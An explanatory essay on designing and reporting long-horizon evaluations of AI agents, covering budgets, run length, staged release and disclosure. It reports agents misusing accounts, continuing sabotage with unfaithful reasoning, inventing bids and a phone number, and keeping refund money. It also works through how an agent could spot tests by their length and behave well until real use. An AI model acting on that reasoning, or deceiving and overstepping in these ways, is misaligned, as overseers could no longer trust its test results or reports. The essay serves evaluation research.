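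Telling an agent its remaining budget can improve its work. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that agents with a running count of their remaining tool calls chose different strategies for large and small budgets and got better results with fewer resources. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not have the count, used up its budget on brute-force searches and failed to answer the question. A capability test should therefore normally show the agent its budget, or the score will partly reflect poor planning that a counter could prevent.

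Better use of searches is weak evidence of whether a shrinking budget makes an agent break rules. Testers can check this in the maintenance test by showing the agent an accurate count of its remaining budget in half the runs, then comparing how often it enters the stranger's password with and without the count when little budget remains. They should compare the same hours in both sets of runs, because misuse late in a run may have other causes, such as a forgotten instruction.

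### An agent that waits until the test is over

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that tests are unlikely to uncover the dangerous tendencies of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and conclude that developers should not be allowed to build such agents. Cohen explained on the Center for AI Policy Podcast that, to find out whether an agent would escape human control, an evaluator has to give it a chance to escape. A real chance is too dangerous, but a capable agent may recognise a fake one, behave well and wait to escape until people are using it for real.

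For a clean test to mislead in this way, four things have to be true:

- The agent has a goal that extends beyond the test.
- It expects to gain by misbehaving later, and to lose that chance if it misbehaves now.
- It can distinguish a test from real use well enough to act on the difference.
- It can behave well consistently for as long as the test lasts.

The agent does not have to be certain that it is in a test. Suppose it thinks this has probability p, would gain G by misbehaving in real use and would lose L if it were caught in a test. Misbehaving now pays only if

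(1 − p) × G > p × L, which means p < G / (G + L)

If the agent stands to lose ten times what it could gain by misbehaving, it will hold back whenever it puts the chance of a test above about 9 per cent. If it expects further opportunities, it has even more reason to wait. The same calculation applies in real use, so an agent that can't rule out a test there will go on behaving well.

The most disputed of these points is whether current agents have goals that extend beyond a test. Cohen and colleagues reason that an agent built to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to remove the people who could withhold that reward. Cohen accepts that harmless long-term planners could exist, but says that nobody knows how to make one reliably. Sceptics reply that developers train today's models on episodes of a week at most, so training should teach them to seek quick rewards and gives them little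 reason to develop goals that take years to achieve.

Cohen's own work gives this reply some support. He has proposed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about its reward in the current episode. The episode ends before the door opens, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the world outside. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also lists a short planning horizon as one way to limit dangerous plans.

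However, short episodes do not guarantee short-term goals. The hopping robot trained on 200 steps learned to keep going for a million, because its training counted the rewards it would have earned after the limit. The sceptics' argument depends on both the episode's length and how developers value what happens afterwards. The argument may also weaken as developers build agents for longer jobs. In a March 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen warned that companies may be heading towards agents with an incentive to block human control, and that the known remedies, including short horizons, seem to make systems less capable.

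An agent's incentive to pass tests is easier to accept. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI paused access to the model and then added safeguards, so an agent that wanted to keep its freedom of action would have had a reason to avoid detection.

Consistent good behaviour is hard for an agent that starts each run without any memory of the others, because it has to decide to wait every time. If it slips in 1 per cent of runs, the chance that 600 independent runs contain no slip is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. Many short runs are therefore a good way to catch an agent that sometimes fails to hide its inclinations, but they won't catch one that almost never fails.

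### Recognising a test

Agents in 2026 often suspected, sometimes wrongly, that they were in a test. But in the cases described earlier, their behaviour did not fit the argument about waiting. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 both attacked outsiders while suspecting or believing that nothing was real.

An agent's belief that it is being tested can therefore make it look more dangerous than it is, or safer if it behaves well to pass. The known cases are mostly of the first kind, but they are a biased sample because investigators study runs that went wrong. They would have had little reason to look at a run in which the agent recognised the test and behaved perfectly.

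Cohen's answer to evidence from current models, which he gave on the podcast, is that tricking agents could work for years, and in hundreds of papers, and still be irrelevant to the first agent that sees through the trick. He is right that a less capable model's failure to hide its behaviour is no assurance about a more capable one. But his claim is hard to test because it is compatible with both agents that fail and agents that pass. The most useful evidence would come from varying how real the situation looks and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. AISI advises evaluators to make tasks and tools realistic, partly so that models are less likely to realise they are in a simulation.

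A short time limit might also reveal to an agent that it is being tested, but only if the agent knows the limit. During the first hour, the agent can't use elapsed time to distinguish a two-hour test with an unannounced limit from a 24-hour job. If real jobs always last a day, telling the agent it has two hours gives it a strong clue. A small, tidy task can also be a clue, even if nobody mentions time.

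A more worrying possibility is that an agent works out when tests normally end. Suppose it thinks that a run is equally likely to be a test or a real job, and knows that every test stops after two hours. In the third hour it can be certain that the job is real. If one test in five instead ran for 24 hours, the chance of a test in the third hour would be

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent

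That is above the 9 per cent threshold, so the agent in the earlier calculation would still hold back. A few long tests can therefore discourage misbehaviour in the later hours of real jobs, even if the tests themselves catch nothing.

An evaluator can adapt the replay method from BAGEN to measure how much the announced limit affects a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The evaluator takes the opening of a run, changes only the stated limit, and asks the model how likely it is that the run is a test. The question may itself arouse suspicion, so the evaluator should compare the answers across versions rather than rely on any single answer. Different answers don't prove that the agent would act differently, so the evaluator also needs to compare its conduct under each limit.

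### Announce, hide, randomise or match

The evaluator can stop a run before the announced limit. For example, it can tell the agent that the job will last 24 hours and disconnect it after two. Those two hours are a better sample of how a real job begins than two hours in which the agent was rushing to finish. The announcement is false, but unlike a false claim that the internet is off, it doesn't lead the agent to mistake real companies for part of an exercise.

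Announcing the true limit is best for measuring ability under a fixed budget, because the agent can plan its work. It also lets the evaluator look for a change in behaviour near the end. But a short announced limit can rush the agent in a way the real job wouldn't, or reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

Hiding the limit keeps the agent from rushing to finish in time, but the agent may still guess the limit. It may also waste effort it would have saved had it known the limit, which makes a capability score hard to interpret. Hidden limits suit propensity tests for jobs with no fixed end, such as answering requests as they arrive.

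If the evaluator hides the limit and makes it random, the agent can't learn when a run will stop. Suppose each run has a 1 in 12 chance of stopping after every hour, up to a maximum of 24 hours. An average run then lasts about 10.5 hours, so 1,200 agent-hours are enough for about 114 runs, of which about 15 reach the last hour. Until that hour, the chance of another stays at 11 in 12, so the agent can never conclude that it has reached the last one. This design is weak if the real job has a known end, because the test will rarely show how the agent behaves as that end approaches.

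When a test will inform a decision about real use, it should by default give the agent the same information it will have in that use. If the company's software will show a clock and a token counter, the test should show them too. The maintenance agent will work a 24-hour shift that ends at a fixed time, and the evaluator should tell it this. The evaluator should then stop most runs early without warning and let some continue to the end. A smaller set of runs with no stated end would show whether knowing the deadline changes the agent's behavior. If the agent misuses accounts mainly in the last hour of shifts with a known end, the company can let it hand unfinished work to the day staff and test it again.

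## Covering a longer span and checking the test against real use

Anyone judging a finished test should compare the length of its runs and what the agent can access with real use. The company knows its maintenance job will last 24 hours, but most developers have to work out the length of real jobs from usage records. These records show that agents still do most of their work in very short stretches.

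### How long agents work unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the programming agent Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell slightly. A two-hour test would outlast more than 99.9 per cent of these stretches, but it would cover only the first 8 per cent of the maintenance job.

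The figures come from interactive sessions with one product, so they exclude jobs that run with nobody present. They also understate how much history an agent accumulates, because that history carries over each time the user replies. In a later analysis, Anthropic put the average user's time with Claude Code at 20 hours a week. An agent could therefore go through several compactions in a day without working alone for more than a few minutes. If the evaluator is worried about forgotten instructions or leftover access, the length of the whole session matters more than the length of each stretch between replies.

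Some companies report much longer unattended runs. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, Wesley ter Haar, an executive at the marketing agency Monks, says that its coding agents worked for 36 to 48 hours without making mistakes. It is easy to check how long the agents ran but harder to establish that they made no mistakes, because they tested and reviewed their own work.

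Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, argues that claims of long-horizon autonomy usually rest on failures nobody has noticed. He recommends mutation testing, which plants faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them, and says the results usually show a high chance that the code is broken without its owners knowing. He draws on his own experience as a software trainer, which is weak evidence of how often long runs fail. But he is right that a long run can contain errors even if nobody complains.

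Long use can also consist of many short runs. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a computer that starts a new Claude Code session five times a day to work on eight of his software projects, or roughly 750 sessions over five months. Holloran reviews the changes before he merges them, and each session picks up whatever has changed since the last one. An evaluator could cover most of this with short runs if some started from the half-finished work of earlier sessions.

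Time is only one of the things to compare. The table shows an invented comparison for the maintenance agent.

| | Real job | Two-hour test run | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 24 hours | 2 hours | 8% |
| Locked accounts the agent meets | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Compactions | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Servers the agent can reach | 60 | 60 | 100% |

Averaging these percentages would be meaningless. The replica contains every server, but the agent never works from a summary of its own history, so the test can't show whether compaction removes rules. Running the test 600 times wouldn't change any of the four percentages.

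The comparison should also include the people the agent can contact, because agents regularly ask them for help. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for missing passwords or access in 12 per cent of cases and for approval in another 11 per cent.

### Starting a run in the middle

Evaluators can observe hour 20 of an agent's work without running the first 19 if they start the agent from a prepared history. The best history is a saved copy of the agent's own record and of every machine it was working on. A transcript from real use is easier to obtain but may not match the files the agent finds when it resumes. Evaluators can also write the history themselves to study rare situations, but the agent might never have got into those situations on its own.

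Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) includes a test of this kind, in which the model had to continue a record that already contained small acts of sabotage against safety research. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, it continued the sabotage more often than earlier models did. Its written reasoning also became a less faithful account of what it was doing, and this effect was much stronger than in the Opus and Sonnet models.

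The same notes quote Anthropic as saying that the model had shown unprecedented reliability, so the company had used it widely, often with more access and less human contact than earlier models. These findings are compatible, because a model that rarely starts to sabotage research may still be more likely to continue once it has started. But less human contact means fewer chances for someone to interrupt the model, and a monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning may miss the sabotage.

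As with AISI's simulated attacks, the risk per job also depends on how often the agent gets into the situation, which a run started from the middle cannot measure. Suppose the maintenance agent searches for a password in 1 of 25 full-length runs. The evaluator resumes from that search 50 times, and the agent logs in 30 times. The estimated risk per job is 4 per cent × 60 per cent, or 2.4 per cent. But 1 search in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 20 per cent, so the risk could be less than 0.1 per cent or as high as 12 per cent, even if the 60 per cent were exact. Resuming from the same search another thousand times would not narrow that range. The 60 per cent also comes from a single search, and the agent might behave differently after another one.

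A better use of the 1,200 agent-hours is to combine full runs with continuations. Twenty-five full jobs take 600 hours. The evaluator saves the state of each at hours 6, 12 and 20, then runs two continuations of two hours from each of the 75 saved states, which takes another 300 hours. The remaining 300 hours go to 150 fresh two-hour runs. Together, the full jobs and the continuations from hour 20 give 75 observations of the agent between hours 20 and 22, though they come from only 25 different histories.

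The results are harder to interpret if the history contains actions the model would not have taken itself. Menon and colleagues found that several newer models continued the drift in an older model's record, although they hardly drifted in their own runs. An agent may continue such a record because it is willing to do harm or because it is trying to be consistent. To tell which, the evaluator can compare three versions of the same history: one that contains the harmful act, one that leaves it out, and one in which somebody else committed it.

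Starting from real records makes a test more realistic, but the task can still reveal that it is a test. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers improved the software around their tests until models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary jobs run in it from data recorded in real use. When asked, the models could still reliably identify the alignment tests because of the tasks themselves. The maintenance agent may likewise recognise a test when a conspicuous password file appears in the twenty-first hour, even if the first twenty hours of history are authentic.

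### A simulated year

Another way to reach late events is to run simulated time faster than real time. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and handles failed deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

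The Japanese site TechFeed puts the starting balance at $500 and the length of a run at 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or 60 to 100 million tokens. A chart from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) gives about 2,000 turns, compared with 75 for typical coding benchmarks. Spread over a simulated year, that is only five or six turns per day. The maintenance agent could easily take 2,000 turns in one shift.

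The Decoder reported that every model had runs that went off course on the original Vending-Bench. For example, an agent would act as if an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then get stuck in a loop or abandon the business. Models that could read more text at once had the same problem. Later models have made steady profits on the second version. The table combines balances from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* and TechFeed with Andon Labs' estimate of what a skilled person could earn.

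| Operator | Balance after a simulated year |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | about $63,000 |

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes the $11,182 to a version of the test in which several models compete. TechFeed's account is more likely to be right, because it gives separate figures for the two versions. In the competitive version, Opus 5 earned about $7,000 and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol.

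How the agents made their money is more relevant to safety than how much they made. Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". Some of this behaviour can only appear over a long period, since an agent has to make an agreement before it can break one. But the standard instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance after one year, so the test measures how it behaves under strong pressure to make a profit, and is much weaker evidence of how it would behave without that pressure.

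Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real shops. It worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in an office. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had installed seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people could do the restocking for a fee. Futurism described a trial at a newspaper's offices in which an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

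The newspaper's agent ran on an older model than the ones in the table, so comparing their results doesn't establish that the simulation overstates how well agents perform. Project Vend doesn't establish this either. Its second phase went better, but IntuitionLabs points out that the model, the instructions, the tools and the agents' roles had all changed together. A fair comparison would use the same model and software in both settings and count how often each kind of error occurred. Even so, real use can involve things that few designers of a simulated shop would think to include, such as a live fish.

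The maintenance test could use compressed time too. If the agent is busy for only 3 of the 24 hours and spends the rest waiting for backups to finish, the evaluator can move the clock forward through the waits. The 1,200 agent-hours would then cover 400 compressed jobs instead of 50 full ones, and a clean record would lower the upper bound on the risk per job from 5.8 per cent to about 0.75 per cent. This holds only if nothing important happens while the agent waits.

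### A few long runs in the open

That condition fails in CRUX #1, a well-documented long run from 2026. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that give an agent a long, messy task, usually in the real world. Researchers do only a few runs, help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, and read the transcripts closely. In CRUX #1, the paper's own example, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

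The agent built a breathing-exercise app, completed the forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. For more than 99 per cent of that time, the agent was only checking whether Apple had decided. These checks cost about $975 of the roughly $1,000 total.

A simulation would probably have skipped the wait and so missed two of the most informative events. The agent forgot where it had stored the login details for the Apple account and had to ask for help before it could resume its checks. Without being prompted, it also cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 by handing the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter memory files. A change like that could matter a great deal in a safety test, because an agent that delegates its work or shortens its notes may also lose the rules it was given.

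The transcript also shows that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to invent the number instead of asking.

A single run can show that a task is possible. The app is in the App Store, so an agent can publish one with very little help. But the run doesn't show how reliable the agent is, because an agent that succeeds only 5 per cent of the time could still succeed on its first attempt. A few such runs aren't enough to rank models either, because two runs of the same model may differ more than runs of two different models.

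The same applies to misconduct. One invented phone number disproves the claim that the agent always asks when it lacks information, but does not show how often the agent invents things. A clean run would have put almost no limit on the estimated risk, since one clean run is compatible with a risk of up to 95 per cent. Long runs are much more useful for finding out what to look for. For example, Kapoor and colleagues report that agents in AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

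Researchers may also be able to shorten long trials by learning their early warning signs. Akkil and colleagues suggest this for their simulated towns, which had begun to diverge within a week. But they would need many complete trials to find out whether the first week predicts the rest.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Even a full-length run in a good replica leaves out the company's real staff and the accounts that nobody remembers. The company can cover these only by putting the agent to real use, but it can start with a small part of the work. For example, it could give the agent ten unimportant servers, keep an engineer on duty, and have a monitor block any login with another person's account. It should write down in advance how many jobs this stage will last, which events would end it, and what result would justify giving the agent more access.

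Real use quickly produces more evidence than the test did. Twenty jobs a night for 30 nights come to 600 jobs, or 14,400 agent-hours, which is 12 times the evaluator's budget. If the monitor would catch every attempt to misuse an account and reports none, the ceiling on the risk per job is about 0.5 per cent. If it would catch only half of the attempts, the ceiling doubles:

3 / (600 × 0.5) = 1 per cent

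The company therefore has to test the monitor as well, by staging some attempts and counting how many it detects.

Anthropic concludes from its own data that monitoring after release is essential, because tests before release can't show how people will use an agent. But it can't reliably link the separate requests from its customers' software into whole sessions, so it could miss a breach made up of steps that each look acceptable. The company running the agent can follow the whole job, so it should keep the transcripts. Chen and colleagues want companies that use agents to share what they learn with evaluators, and want evaluation of agents in public services to continue from the first day of use.

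Supervision changes as people get used to an agent. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it in about 9 per cent of stretches of work, compared with 5 per cent for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Still, a safe first month with an engineer approving every action does not show that the agent will be safe once she stops approving each one. The company should treat looser supervision as a new stage, just like access to more servers.

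One objection to staged release is that it makes users and the public part of the test. A company that uses the agent has at least chosen to do so and can benefit from it, unlike a customer whose data the agent leaks. Developers also have a commercial reason to release early and call what follows testing.

Staged release is a reasonable last part of a test only if earlier tests have made severe harm unlikely, the people exposed know about it, and somebody can stop the agent in time. The argument for it is that nobody can make a test completely realistic, so the first real users will always face some untested risk, and it is better to expose a few of them under close watch than everyone at once. This is convincing when the company can undo the harm. Anthropic judged that only 0.8 per cent of the 998,481 agent actions it sampled were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. The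 argument fails when a single failure could be catastrophic, because the company would learn of the danger by causing the harm.

The stages also have to last long enough to reveal failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model's release in September 2026, describes a rollout that began with a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Suppose the first organisations ran 100 day-long jobs a day for five days. A failure that occurs in 1 job in 1,000 would have had only a 39 per cent chance of appearing at least once. A few days are enough to catch common failures, but the first stage would have to be much larger or last for weeks to catch rare ones.

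### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge whether a test covers their own use only if the report describes both the test and the use. Suppose the evaluator of the maintenance agent carries out the combined plan and sees no misuse. The evaluator could truthfully report "no unauthorised logins in 325 runs", but the two-hour limit cut off 300 of those runs, or 92 per cent. Only 25 runs lasted a whole job, and those runs alone put an upper limit of about 11 per cent on the risk per job.

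*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes what an evaluator should record. The record should cover the inputs, including the task, the tools, the conditions that stop a run and any standing instructions from the developer. These come from several places, so it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards exactly what the agent saw. The evaluator should also record why each run stopped and what instructions the human or automated grader received, since grading errors can look like failures of the agent.

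Reading the transcripts can change the result considerably. On τ-Bench Airline, a customer service test, Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had led evaluators to understate by nearly 50 per cent how often leading agents solved a task in all five attempts. They advise that a search for rare and serious acts, such as deleting a database, should flag too much rather than too little, because a person can quickly check a few false alarms.

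Evaluators should also keep the transcripts after publication. After the incidents with Mythos 5, AISI began scanning about 40,000 stored samples from past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to The Record. The report should also state whether evaluators saw the agent's full reasoning or only a summary. Chen and colleagues note that leading developers now provide summaries. In one of AISI's Mythos 5 transcripts, the model that wrote the summary appeared to refuse to continue, with a message that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering or compromised accounts. Summaries may therefore be least complete when the agent is reasoning about harmful actions, which is the reasoning evaluators most need to see.

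The table applies a disclosure list to the main account of CRUX #1.

| What to disclose | What Kapoor and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Run limits | A large initial budget, but no stated maximum for time, tokens or cost |
| Why the run stopped | Apple approved the app and it was published |
| Share of runs truncated | None of one main run; two dry runs stopped before submission by design |
| Scope | A Mac with administrator rights, the live internet, and Apple, GitHub and Gmail accounts |
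| Stopping point for harmful acts | Daily checks and human approval before publication, but no list of acts that would end the run |
| What the agent was told | That this was an evaluation, that avoidable help would count against it, and that it could freely ask for some kinds of help |
| Help from people | Five interventions, one of them due to a mistake by the agent |
| Transcripts | Released in full |
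| Use the claim covers | Publishing a simple app, based on a single case |

This is a good report by current standards. Kapoor and colleagues say that almost every earlier test of this kind lacked a clear definition of what it measured, a record of human help, public transcripts or results that reported cost and ability together. The report documents interventions especially well, including the fact that blaming one crash on the software rather than the agent was a judgement call.

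The gaps in the table matter little for the claim that an agent can publish an app, because the agent did it, but they would matter much more for a claim about safety. Without a stated maximum, readers can't tell how long the researchers would have let a struggling agent continue. The missing list of acts that would end the run is more serious, because the agent was dealing with a real company. The researchers found the invented phone number only when they reviewed the transcript, and they now recommend a monitor that raises an alarm while the agent is working.

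The last row of the table is the most likely to prevent misuse of a result. For the maintenance agent, the evaluator could write that the findings apply to 24-hour jobs on the company's internal servers, with this version of the model and its software, an engineer on call and no internet access. If the company later gives the agent a week-long job, or runs it without an engineer on call, it will need new evidence.
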